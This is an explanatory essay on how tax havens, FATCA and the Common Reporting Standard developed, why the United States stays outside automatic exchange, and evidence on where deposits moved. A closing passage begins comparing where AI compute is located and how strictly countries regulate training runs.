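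Ingraham applied the condition generously. The new announcements had not yet given French tax inspectors access to Swiss bank accounts, and some of the countries still had to change their laws and renegotiate their treaties. Switzerland signed its revised treaty with the United States in September 2009, but the Americans did not ratify it until 2019, and until then the old standard of "tax fraud and the like" remained in force between them. The Bahamas could have cited its own letter as good reason to keep waiting. Ingraham did not go so far as to declare the field level, and he mentioned the coming G20 summit in the same statement.

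### Why they moved

Switzerland had refused the standard since abstaining in 1998, through seven years of conditional commitments by tax havens. Neither the letters from small centres nor anything the Bahamas or Guernsey did in early 2009 gave it a new reason to accept. The pressure came from larger countries. A disk of client names from a Liechtenstein bank had exposed German tax evaders, American investigators were pursuing thousands of undeclared accounts at UBS, and the financial crisis had made governments keener to collect the tax they were owed. Belgium had started to move a little earlier, accepting the standard in a 2008 treaty with the United States.

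But the UBS case cannot explain why Luxembourg, Austria, Hong Kong and Singapore changed their policies at about the same time as Switzerland. All five faced the summit on 2 April and the prospect of appearing on a list. The timing supports this explanation, since data went to the G20 on 5 March and the announcements followed eight days later. Gurría said that the approaching summit had reinforced the OECD's work. His letter to Frieden also suggests that the minister was thinking about a new list, since Gurría begins by denying that the OECD was developing new criteria for one.

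The data sent to the G20 could embarrass countries that the OECD's earlier lists had spared, because agreements that met the standard were counted in the same way for Luxembourg as for the Bahamas. Luxembourg had dozens of tax treaties, but a treaty did not count if it allowed bank secrecy to block a request for information. In 2002 the Bahamas had asked for sanctions that would apply to OECD members and non-members alike, and the G20 came closer to providing them than the OECD had.

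It is harder to tell whether the small centres acted from fear or principle. Ingraham could truthfully say that his competitors were accepting the standard, so his government did what its letter had promised. But the Bahamas was held to the same number of agreements as everyone else, and would probably have had to sign some even if Switzerland had held out. Since the pressure reached the Bahamas and its rivals together, nobody can tell what it would have done without it. The condition made it easier to give way, because Ingraham could present the change as keeping an old promise.

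Luxembourg's own condition was not met in 2009. The EU did not yet have the agreements with all five neighbours that Article 10 required, and exchange on request was a smaller duty than the automatic exchange that Article 10 postponed. That March, Belgium decided to exchange information automatically from 2010 without waiting for other countries, as the directive had always allowed. Luxembourg and Austria kept their withholding tax. According to Out-Law News, they also blocked a Commission proposal of November 2008 to close loopholes in the directive, because they feared losing customers to less transparent places. The revision passed only in 2014, after the EU had made progress in talks on similar rules with Switzerland and the other four. This timing fits a fear of Swiss competition better than a wish to keep secrecy whatever other countries did, although the delay also gave Luxembourg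 and Austria five more years of secrecy.

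## How the United States stayed outside automatic exchange

In 2010, while Luxembourg was still defending its withholding tax, the United States Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) without waiting for an international agreement. Under FATCA, banks around the world automatically report their American customers every year. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) of 2014 copied much of FATCA's design, but the United States never joined the CRS and still receives much more information than it sends.

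The OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information (AEOI)* (2025) lists CRS commitments as of December 2025. It gives a year of first exchange for 129 jurisdictions, among them the Bahamas, Switzerland and Luxembourg. Another 42, all developing countries, have not set a date. The United States is in neither group and appears only in a footnote, where the OECD explains that the country has exchanged information under FATCA since 2015.

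### A tax on banks that refuse

A foreign bank complies with FATCA in three steps:

1. It registers with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority.
2. It searches its accounts for signs of an American owner, such as a US address or birthplace. If a company that mainly holds investments has an account, the bank must find out whether Americans control the company.
3. Every year it reports each American customer's name, address, taxpayer number, account balance and income from the account.

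The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so the search also picks up a French resident who was born in Boston and left as a baby.

If a bank refuses, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30% and send the money to the IRS. A bank that receives $10 million a year in such payments, for itself and its clients, would lose $3 million, even if it had only one American customer. The cost of refusing therefore depends on how much the bank invests in the United States, not on how much American money it hides. Withholding began in July 2014. Congress had also wanted the tax to apply to proceeds from selling American shares and bonds, but the Treasury postponed this and in 2018 proposed to drop it.

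Unlike the OECD's defensive measures, this tax needed only one government to impose it and fell directly on banks. It also threatened Swiss and Bahamian banks from the same date, so neither country's government had much reason to insist that the other go first.

Many countries' laws forbade banks to send client data to a foreign government. In 2012, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom worked out a solution with the United States, which eventually reached agreements with more than 100 governments. Under the more common type, Model 1, a bank reports to its own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, which Switzerland chose at first, the bank reports directly to the IRS. Banks in a country with an agreement generally avoid the withholding tax if they follow its terms.

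FATCA also weakened Luxembourg's position inside the European Union. A 2011 EU directive barred any member that co-operated more widely with an outside country from refusing the same co-operation to other members, so Luxembourg could hardly withhold account holders' names from France if it sent them to the United States. In April 2013 Luxembourg announced that it would start automatic exchange in 2015, although nobody had yet met the conditions in Article 10 of the Savings Directive.

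### What the United States sends back

Some Model 1 agreements are reciprocal, which means that the IRS also sends data to its partner. The Cayman Islands, which have no income tax to enforce, took a version without this. Even under a reciprocal agreement, the two sides exchange different things:

| | CRS requires | Partner sends to the United States | United States sends to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
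| Account balance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interest on bank deposits | Yes | Yes | Only for accounts that individuals hold, if it exceeds $10 a year |
| Dividends | From any country | From any country | From American sources only |
| Proceeds from selling investments | Yes | Yes | No |
| People who control an investment-holding company | Yes, if they live in a partner country | Yes, if they are American | No |

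The American column reflects what banks in the United States already had to report for American tax purposes. The Treasury had to extend those duties even to provide the interest figures, so in 2012 it ordered banks to report interest paid to foreign individuals, which the United States does not tax. Bankers' associations in Florida and Texas sued unsuccessfully to stop the rule.

Suppose the dentist in Lyon has $1 million in undeclared money at an American bank that pays 4% interest, or $40,000 a year. If the account is in her own name, the IRS reports to France her name, address and account number, and the $40,000 in interest. It does not report the balance, though an inspector could estimate it from the interest. If the account paid no interest, the IRS would report nothing.

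She could instead set up a corporation in Delaware and have it open the account. The account holder is then an American company, so the IRS has nothing to send to France. The company owes American tax on the interest, but the $1 million stays hidden from France. The bank should know who she is, because American banks have had to identify the main owners of companies that open accounts since 2018. However, it does not have to report her name to the IRS to pass on to France.

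If the same Delaware company opened its account in Luxembourg, the bank there would have to identify the dentist as the person in control. Luxembourg would then send France her name, the balance and the interest. FATCA protects the United States from tax evasion by its own residents in the same way. If a dentist in Ohio hid money in a French company's account in Paris, the bank would have to report him.

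France can still ask the IRS about the Delaware company. The OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2018), which reviewed how the United States handles such requests, found that US authorities had broad powers to obtain information and gave good answers. But France would first have to suspect her and think to ask the United States.

Even a request could once have failed if she had used a limited liability company (LLC) with a single owner. A 2011 review quoted by the Tax Justice Network found that "there may be no information available" about the owner if the LLC had no tax connection with the United States. Since 2017 such companies have had to file an annual return identifying any foreign owner. The return helps the IRS answer a request, but the IRS does not automatically forward the owner's name.

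### The argument over equivalence

The United States argues that FATCA already serves the purpose of the CRS. FATCA came first, it provides for automatic exchange with many countries, and the United States would have to build a second reporting system to join the CRS. The OECD footnote mentions the FATCA exchanges and adds that the reciprocal agreements acknowledge the need for "equivalent levels" of exchange.

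Critics reply that the exchange is unequal and leaves out many countries. The Tax Justice Network's *OECD stretches the truth to give the US a better transparency rating* (2018) compared the United States with Ghana. The United States belonged only to the original version of the multilateral tax convention, which covers exchanges with OECD countries. Ghana could exchange information with every other party to the newer version. Ghana also required companies to register their owners with a public authority, which the United States did not. Both countries had the same rating for ownership information.

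The critics have the better case. FATCA is roughly equivalent to the CRS in the information the United States receives, but not in the information it sends. In the FATCA agreements, the United States promises to work towards equal exchange, which it would not need to do if exchange were already equal.

That promise was also weak. The United States committed to pursuing regulations and supporting legislation, but it could not promise that Congress would pass any. The two sides were to discuss progress before the end of 2016, with no penalty if there was none. The Bahamian commitment of 2002 had also depended on a legislature, but the Bahamas could wait for its competitors. America's partners had to send their data whether or not Congress acted, or their banks would face the withholding tax.

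From 2013, President Obama's budgets proposed requiring American banks to report to the IRS account balances and the foreign owners of certain companies. The Treasury repeated the request in May 2016, a month after the Panama Papers leak exposed the owners of thousands of offshore companies. The Biden administration proposed similar rules in 2022, but Congress passed none of these proposals.

Banks opposed the extra reporting, and many Republicans wanted to repeal FATCA. The United States also had little to gain, because it was already receiving the information it wanted. Full reciprocity would have imposed costs on American banks mainly to help other countries collect their taxes. A partner country could have stopped sending data in protest, but its own banks would then have faced the 30% tax.

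The OECD did not put much pressure on the United States either. In 2018 it revised the criteria it used to identify uncooperative jurisdictions for the G20. A jurisdiction had to pass two of three tests, which concerned exchange on request, the CRS and the breadth of its treaty network. Knobel pointed out in *Blacklist, whitewashed*, an article for the Tax Justice Network, that the United States could pass without the CRS. A jurisdiction could also be listed solely for failing to implement the CRS, but only if the failure was "contrary to its commitment". The Bahamas could be listed on this ground because it had made a commitment, but the United States could not because it had made none.

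That wording reflects the fact that a country cannot break a commitment it has not made. But the OECD does not always wait for a commitment. Its *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* describes a process for identifying further jurisdictions that should take part, "designed to maintain a level playing field". In 2025 the process identified Morocco, which had volunteered to start exchanging that year but had not done so. The OECD now expects Morocco to start by 2028 at the latest, but it has set no such date for the United States.

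### Company owners and the 2026 review

Congress did act on anonymous companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who really own or control them, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Reporting began on 1 January 2024. The law would have given American authorities a record of who owned the dentist's company, but it would not have given France automatic reports about her.

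The law soon improved the country's rating from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. In March 2024 the FATF raised the United States from Non Compliant to Largely Compliant on company ownership, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

A year later the Treasury reversed its policy. On 2 March 2025 it announced it would not enforce penalties against domestic companies, and later that month it issued an interim rule exempting every company created in the United States, according to CU Times' *Treasury Suspends BOI Reporting, Credit Unions See Short-Term Regulatory Win* (2025). The exemption also covered the companies' owners, including foreigners like the dentist.

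The Global Forum's June 2026 monitoring report on 39 jurisdictions covers exchange of information on request, so it does not assess the United States' absence from the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Its summary chapter, the OECD's *Outcomes and aggregate results* (2026), tracks 217 recommendations from earlier reviews and finds that governments had resolved 69 and failed to address 29.

The United States had resolved at least one recommendation about its practice, but it is not on the list of countries that had resolved recommendations about their laws. It had left at least one recommendation entirely unaddressed. The Forum asks for a timetable and annual updates when a government has made no material progress in more than three years. The United States, the Cayman Islands, Curaçao and Jamaica must report back by 31 March 2027.

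The OECD's chapter on the United States criticises the country's ownership rules. *OECD Scolds US On Beneficial Ownership; Ratings Cut Unlikely* (Burroughes, 2026) quotes its finding that "there is no enforcement of penalties or fines" on domestic or foreign entities that fail to report their owners. The OECD also found that American law did not fully require anyone to identify the beneficial owners of trusts, and that the definition of a beneficial owner in tax filings was "deficient". *Tax News & Views International Weekly* (Parker, 2026) reports its conclusion that lawsuits against the Act and the interim rule had eroded earlier progress.

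None of this changed the United States' overall rating of Largely Compliant, which it had held since 2018. David Wallace Wilson, a Geneva lawyer whom Burroughes quotes, did not expect the Global Forum to lower it. He also asked what would happen if the Americans failed to send their update in March.

Two months after the report, the Treasury made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final rule on 11 August, effective three days later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the rule "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". FinCEN also said it would delete the information it held on US persons.

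Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. If the dentist registered her Jersey company in Florida, it would have to name her, but a new company she set up in Florida would not. The exemption is meant to relieve American small businesses, but it also covers American companies owned entirely by foreigners.

The Treasury argues that the Act gives it broad authority to grant exemptions and that investigators have other ways to trace owners. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia challenged the exemption in a federal court in Oregon. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* summarises their argument that FinCEN in effect rewrote the Act by exempting nearly all the entities Congress meant to cover. The states also want the court to stop the deletion. The lawsuit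 has not suspended the exemption, but domestic companies might have to report again if the states win.

### A different approach to crypto-assets

The United States has been more willing to join the OECD's system for digital assets. Under the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) of 2022, crypto exchanges and brokers report their customers' transactions, and tax authorities send the data to the countries where the customers live. In November 2023 the United States and 47 other jurisdictions said in a joint statement, the U.S. Treasury's *Collective Engagement to Implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework*, that they intended to start exchanging this data by 2027. They also promised to update the CRS, but only for "those of us" that had signed up to it, so the United States could join without making any commitment on the CRS.

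The American date has since slipped twice. The OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2025) listed the United States under 2028. A list from Japan's National Tax Agency, *CARFに基づく自動的情報交換の実施時期に関する国際的な状況* (2026), shows that by 1 January 2026 the United States was the only jurisdiction with a date of 2029, while 48 were to start in 2027 and 27 in 2028. Other governments were late too, and six of them, including Switzerland, Canada and Bermuda, had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the previous June.

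The United States probably has more to gain from this framework than from the CRS, because FATCA already brings in data on bank accounts but was not designed for crypto exchanges. EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) explains that if the United States took part, it would learn about Americans' digital assets abroad and tell other countries about their residents' assets in America.

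A White House working group recommended in July 2025 that the Treasury consider proposing regulations for this purpose. It argued that the framework would discourage Americans from moving assets to offshore exchanges and would ease concerns that American exchanges could be at a disadvantage without it. The small centres had also given concern about competitive disadvantage as a reason to wait.

By November 2025, the White House budget office was reviewing the Treasury's draft regulations on crypto reporting (Pinner, 2025, *OMB Reviewing Treasury Regs On OECD Crypto Reporting*). In April 2026, an OECD official was still waiting to see them and said that they would help "test the waters" with business. The Treasury had apparently still not published them by early December. Exchanges in 2029 would cover transactions in 2028, so American brokers would need final rules in time to start collecting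 data in January 2028.

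## What the American absence changed

The United States stayed out of the CRS, but few other financial centres did. The Bahamas, Guernsey, Jersey and the Cook Islands, which had all attached conditions to their promises in 2002, now send account data to dozens of countries every year. The American absence had a clearer effect on bank deposits. Foreigners' deposits in American banks rose when other centres began to report, although economists cannot be sure how much of the rise came from people avoiding the CRS.

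### A common timetable

In 2014 the Global Forum invited all its members except developing countries without a financial centre to commit to the CRS. By accepting, a government promised to start in 2017 or 2018 and, as the OECD explains, to exchange data with every interested country that could keep the data safe. In 2002 each centre had written its own letter and chosen its own comparison group, but in 2014 every centre received the same offer at the same time. Each then had three or four years to see whether its rivals were preparing before it had to send any data.

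Singapore still required a level playing field. Its finance minister, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, told parliament on 3 November 2014 that more than 90 jurisdictions, including Switzerland and Hong Kong, had endorsed the standard, and that Singapore would implement it by 2018 on three conditions. Partner countries had to have a strong rule of law and be able to keep the data confidential, they had to send equivalent data back, and there had to be a level playing field among "all major financial centres", of which he named Hong Kong, Dubai, Switzerland and Luxembourg. His reply appears in the Ministry of Finance's *Singapore's Implementation of Global Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information* (2014).

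Tharman did not name the United States. Read literally, "all major financial centres" includes New York, so Singapore could have used the condition to wait indefinitely. It repeated the condition when it signed an agreement with Britain, according to *Singapore and the United Kingdom Sign Agreement for Automatic Exchange*, a release from its tax authority, IRAS, and again when it signed the multilateral agreement that puts the CRS into effect. But the four centres he had named were enough for Singapore to go ahead, and in January 2018 it announced that it had activated 61 exchange relationships for that year.

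The Bahamas committed in October 2014 and dropped its old level-playing-field condition. According to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Bahamas Targets End of September for AEOI/CRS Legislation Review* (2016), the government instead asked for time to pass the necessary laws, a high level of data protection, and proof that each receiving country would keep the information confidential and use it only for the agreed purpose. None of these requests concerned competitors. The second condition in the Bahamas' 2002 letter had covered all OECD members, so if the country had applied it to the CRS, it could have refused to start until the United States joined. An account of the country's policy in The Bahamas Investor (2016), a business magazine, treats the level playing field as a "key pre-condition" achieved in 2009, though Prime Minister Ingraham had claimed only "much progress" at the time.

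The Bahamas tried to keep control over who received its data by negotiating separately with each "appropriate" partner, much as centres had done in their slow agreements to exchange data on request. The OECD wanted it to join the multilateral tax convention, which lets a country exchange data with many others under a single treaty. According to The Tribune's *OECD urged G-20 to press Bahamas over tax exchange*, the OECD named 15 jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, Panama, Vanuatu and the United Arab Emirates, that had neither signed the convention nor expressed interest in it. The Bahamas later joined and amended its law accordingly. It began exchanging data in September 2018, and its finance minister, Peter Turnquest, said the work would help protect the industry from threats such as blacklisting, as IFC Review reported.

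Switzerland, which many centres had waited for, now worried about other countries' standards. Swissinfo's *OECD insists tax playing field will be level* reports that the country signed up only after insisting on rules to ensure a level playing field. Some in Switzerland feared that rival centres would take part but send poor data, for instance by failing to find the real owners of trusts. Grace Perez-Navarro, a senior OECD tax official, admitted to journalists in Zurich that "at the moment there is not a level playing field", but expected the Global Forum's reviews to create one.

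Fabrice Filliez, Switzerland's representative on the Forum, said that the Swiss government would itself decide for each partner whether to begin exchanging data, would keep that decision under review, and could suspend the exchange if the partner broke the rules. These controls probably protect clients' data better than they protect Swiss banks from competition. If Switzerland thought the Cayman Islands was failing to identify the owners of trusts, it could stop sending data there, but the Cayman government, which has no income tax, would have little use for the data. Switzerland also could not use these controls against the United States, which gets its Swiss data under FATCA.

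FATCA also helps explain why centres joined so readily. Tharman pointed out that Singapore had already changed its law so that its banks could comply with FATCA. Because the CRS followed FATCA's design, the United States had made it cheaper for banks in Singapore and Nassau to report other countries' residents too.

### The centres that delayed

Panama was the most reluctant of the larger centres. The day after 51 jurisdictions signed the multilateral agreement in Berlin in October 2014, it issued a communiqué about re-examining the standard, saying it wanted to avoid policies that would cause "immediate impoverishment", according to My Panama Lawyer (2014), a law blog. In October 2015 it promised to exchange data from 2018. When the Global Forum asked in February 2016 whether it had meant this, Panama said no, according to the Tax Justice Network. The Cook Islands and Bahrain were also still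 resisting in 2015.

By April 2016 the OECD had counted 98 commitments, the latest from Nauru and Vanuatu. It said two financial centres, Panama and Bahrain, had yet to commit, according to TaxLive's *Concrete actions needed to advance global tax transparency, OECD says*. The OECD evidently did not include the United States among the financial centres yet to commit.

In April 2016, the Panama Papers put Panama's law firms on front pages around the world. On 15 April the G20 finance ministers, meeting in Washington, called on all financial centres that had not committed to do so without delay, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *G20 Financial Officials on Tax Information Sharing and Financial Transparency* (2016). They threatened "defensive measures" against those that did not, as reported in tralac's *G-20 threatens penalties on tax havens after Panama Papers* (2016). Read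 literally, the call included the United States, a G20 member and the host of the meeting.

Panama gave way four days later and announced that it would apply the standard from 2018 on a "bilateral and reciprocal basis", according to EY's *Panama commits to implementing the OECD's Common Reporting Standard as of 2018* (2016). On 9 May the OECD announced commitments from Panama, Bahrain, Lebanon, Nauru and Vanuatu, which brought the total to 101, as BNamericas' *Panama said to commit to global tax standard* reported. Panama signed the multilateral convention that October, although EY noted that this did not oblige it to exchange data automatically with every other signatory.

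The American position did not change in those weeks, so it cannot explain why Panama stopped resisting. A scandal and a threat from the G20 explain it much better. Panama might have committed sooner if the United States had joined in 2014, but Panama's stated worry was about its own economy.

The centres that held out longest have since built up networks much like those of their rivals. The OECD counts the partners to which each one sent data:

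| | When it committed | Partners in 2018 | Partners in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 2014 | 36 | 83 |
| Hong Kong | By November 2014 | 40 | 84 |
| Singapore | November 2014 | 50 | 86 |
| Bahamas | October 2014 | 36 | 66 |
| Cook Islands | 2015 or early 2016 | 45 | 83 |
| Vanuatu | By April 2016 | 20 | 67 |
| Panama | April 2016 | 32 | 87 |

Among the places that promised to start in 2018, Dominica sent nothing until 2021, Sint Maarten sent nothing until 2022, and Trinidad and Tobago has still not begun. Nauru, which once had 400 offshore banks, now has no financial institutions that would need to report.

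Many poorer countries have not joined the CRS. By 2022, more than 80% of high-income countries had adopted it, but fewer than 20% of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income ones had, according to Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel's *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?* (2026). The paper suggests that tax authorities in poorer countries may lack the staff to use the data. A country must also be able to send data securely before it can receive any, and the American absence explains neither problem.

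### Who has to join

After the invitations of 2014, the Global Forum also gave a date for starting automatic exchange to Kuwait and Oman, which joined the Forum later. Through the process it applied to Morocco in 2025, it has also named Kazakhstan, Thailand, Jordan and Montenegro as "jurisdictions of relevance", meaning countries whose absence could make the playing field uneven. Thailand began exchanging data in 2023 and had 67 partners by 2025, but Jordan and Montenegro have missed their dates.

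The United States has been a much more obvious candidate than Montenegro, which has a little over 600,000 inhabitants. It belongs to the Forum and has the world's largest financial centre. It is not a developing country and has made no commitment to the standard, although the OECD writes that all the Forum's members are committed and that only developing countries without a financial centre may choose their own timetable.

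The European Union has treated the United States similarly. In December 2017 it published a list of non-cooperative jurisdictions, whose criteria include automatic exchange under the CRS. In January 2018 the EU's economic affairs commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, said that a dozen listed countries had already sent further commitments, according to Steptoe's *Panama Joins Common Reporting Standard Convention*.

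The EU's list includes American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, but not the United States. These territories cannot make international agreements, so the US Treasury wrote to the EU about them in December 2025. According to the Council of the European Union's *Code of Conduct Group report to the Council* (2026), EU officials accepted that existing American treaties gave the territories a sufficient legal basis for exchanging information. They still found fault with the territories on automatic exchange, which is one reason Guam is listed, but welcomed the Treasury's plans to send account data from Guam and the Virgin Islands through its network of tax treaties.

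The EU has also treated Türkiye gently. It told Türkiye to exchange data with every member state by the end of 2020. Türkiye still does not exchange data with one of them, yet in February 2026 officials recommended leaving it on the EU's second list, which is for countries that have promised to improve.

A small centre could fairly call the American absence from the CRS a double standard, and that absence has made the CRS harder to defend as a rule for everyone. But the loss of legitimacy has had little visible effect on commitments. Singapore, the Bahamas and Panama all set conditions on their commitments, and none demanded that the United States join.

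### Where the deposits went

A French resident who wanted to avoid the CRS in 2016 could have moved her savings from Jersey to a bank in Miami. In *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (2018, revised 2020), Casi, Spengel and Stage looked for signs of such moves. They used quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements, as Johannesen and Zucman had in their study of the 2009 treaties. The data run from the end of 2014 to September 2017 and cover deposits that residents of 41 EU and OECD countries held in six havens (Guernsey, Hong Kong, the Isle of Man, Jersey, Luxembourg and Switzerland) and 23 other countries, including the United States.

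The method is to compare changes. Ordinary business should move deposits in Jersey and in Belgium in much the same way, whereas people hiding money should react to the CRS mainly in havens. An extra fall in the havens after the CRS arrived is therefore an estimate of its effect. Casi and colleagues added a separate term for the United States:

log(deposits) = constant + β₁ × (after CRS × haven) + β₂ × (after CRS × United States) + pair effect + effect of saver's country in that quarter + error.

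The pair effect is the same as in Johannesen and Zucman's study. The next term controls for anything that made residents of a given country, such as France, move money abroad in a particular quarter.

Deposits in a haven fell by about 12% relative to the other countries once the haven had passed its CRS law, or $46 billion across the six havens. Deposits by savers from outside the EU, whom the Savings Directive had not covered, fell by about 28%. Deposits in the United States rose by about 11%, or $60 billion, after January 2016. In the journal version, Casi and colleagues (2020) put the fall in the havens at about $45 billion and the rise in the United States at about $55 billion.

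The comparison with Britain supports their explanation. Britain had joined the CRS, and its estimated gain was smaller and could easily be due to chance. If savers had wanted only a large and safe financial centre, London should have gained as well. Casi and colleagues also found no significant rise in Luxembourg, Guernsey, Hong Kong or Switzerland.

The American estimate is still weaker than the one for the havens because it depends on a single country. Anything else that drew foreign money to the United States at the start of 2016 would look like an effect of the CRS. Casi and colleagues checked American economic growth and found nothing unusual, but growth would not necessarily reveal the effect of interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raised in December 2015 for the first time in almost a decade. However, foreign deposits levelled off after September 2017 while rates kept rising throughout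 2018, which fits a single wave of relocation somewhat better than a response to interest rates.

The data also cannot be used to trace a particular sum from Jersey to Miami. They record only how much the residents of one country keep in another, so some of the $60 billion may have come from places other than the six havens, or from people with nothing to hide.

Other gaps in the data could make the estimate too low. It leaves out shares and bonds, as well as savers from China and most of Latin America. It also misses deposits held through Delaware companies, because the data show only the immediate owner of a deposit. If the dentist's company puts her money in an American bank, the statistics record a domestic deposit by an American firm.

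The losses varied between havens. Casi and colleagues estimated the effect for each centre separately and found that deposits fell by about 13% in Guernsey and by about 19% in Jersey and the Isle of Man together, but hardly changed in Luxembourg. The islands had warned since 2000 that business would move to less transparent rivals. These figures fit that warning, although some clients may have declared their money or spent it instead of moving it.

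### Money that stays hidden inside the system

Tax authorities can now see far more offshore wealth, even without American participation. In *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, Parrinello (2026) reviews ten years of the CRS for the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris. People keep about as much money offshore as before, but less of it is hidden. In Denmark, where researchers worked with the tax administration, automatic exchange may have closed about 70% of the gap between the tax due on offshore wealth and the tax paid. Parrinello warns that other countries may not do as well.

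Parrinello counts countries that stay outside the CRS among its weaknesses, but it also has weaknesses within participating centres. Havens report about 40% less wealth than researchers estimate they hold. One bank in the Isle of Man was not responsible for reporting 81% of the wealth that residents of CRS countries held there. The rules left this to funds, trust companies and other firms, some of which the clients controlled. Other people bought property, which the CRS does not cover. About $45 billion that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate. That is three-quarters of the increase in American deposits, which Casi and colleagues first estimated at $60 billion.

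These problems would remain even if the United States joined. For example, American membership would not make an Isle of Man trust company report its own clients honestly.

South Africa's tax records show that the effect of exchanging account data depends heavily on how a government uses it. Johannesen and colleagues matched CRS and FATCA reports on about a million foreign accounts with tax returns and audits. South Africans declared about $200 million a year in foreign financial income before automatic exchange and about $400 million from 2017. Nearly all the increase came from people with large accounts. But foreign banks' reports implied a true figure of about $800 million, so roughly half remained undeclared.

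The tax authority could already see or infer the undeclared half from the reports, so the American absence does not explain why it went undeclared. The authority made little use of the data. People who left out their foreign income were only about one percentage point more likely to have their returns corrected than similar people who declared it, and about five points more likely if the income was very large. They were less likely to be audited, probably because declaring foreign income made a return look complicated and drew the inspectors' attention.

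The study also includes a rare estimate of how much one country's residents hold in American banks. These banks do not report balances to South Africa, so Johannesen and colleagues estimated them from the interest and dividends. The estimate for 2021 was less than $1 billion, out of about $85 billion that South Africans held abroad. About three-quarters of that total was in havens such as Switzerland, Luxembourg and Singapore, all of which report under the CRS.

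The estimate could miss a larger leak, because accounts that paid no interest or belonged to Delaware companies would not appear in the American reports. Evaders would choose those accounts. South Africans may also have less reason to bank in Miami than Mexicans or Venezuelans do. Still, the estimate suggests that most owners of offshore accounts did not rush to move their money to the United States, even though they could have hidden it better there.

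Leakage is the form of damage with the most evidence, but its known size is modest. Even if the whole $60 billion had been moved to avoid the CRS, it would be less than 0.5% of the nearly €13 trillion that governments reported to one another in 2024. The wealth missing from the havens' own reports is probably worth well over a trillion dollars.

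## Which countries host AI computing and how strictly they regulate it

No treaty yet limits how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI model. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no such limit. For now, therefore, there can only be potential AI havens, meaning jurisdictions that would attract developers by not applying limits that other countries have agreed on.

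Countries already differ in how they regulate AI developers. To build a large model, a developer carries out a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model over weeks or months. Compute means these chips and the data centres that house them. In this comparison, a country's rules are lax if they impose no binding duty to license, report or limit large training runs, even if they are strict about privacy or chip exports.

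### Where the compute is

No government publishes a full register of AI chips, so all the figures are estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, works from customs records because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, and trade statistics show where they go next. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number but relies more on weaker ones.

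Other estimates start from lists of known sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), also from Epoch AI, collected public information on more than 500 AI supercomputers and put about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. The list covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese figures are lower bounds because China discloses little. The two methods agree well on the American share but less well on China's.

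The European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project, assumes roughly 5% for Europe.

The Gulf states matter more for the computing capacity they plan to build than for what they have now. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, projects that they could together account for 5–10% of the world's new AI chip capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A long war with Iran could cancel this advantage. In the researchers' ten-country model, a year's delay and higher building and insurance costs would move the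 UAE from first place to sixth.

Malaysia's share is harder to estimate, partly because some chips that arrive there seem to leave unrecorded. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz treats the gap as a sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. The world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, according to the university institute Stanford HAI (2026).

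A country can host AI compute that foreign companies control. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where the activity takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four.

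The user may be in yet another country. According to Epoch AI, American export controls in April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to rent compute outside China, with some restrictions. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips owned by an American company, and all three governments would have some claim to regulate the training.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI sites with the largest in the world. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, runs the Chinese site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. SpaceX runs the larger one, Colossus 2, in Tennessee.

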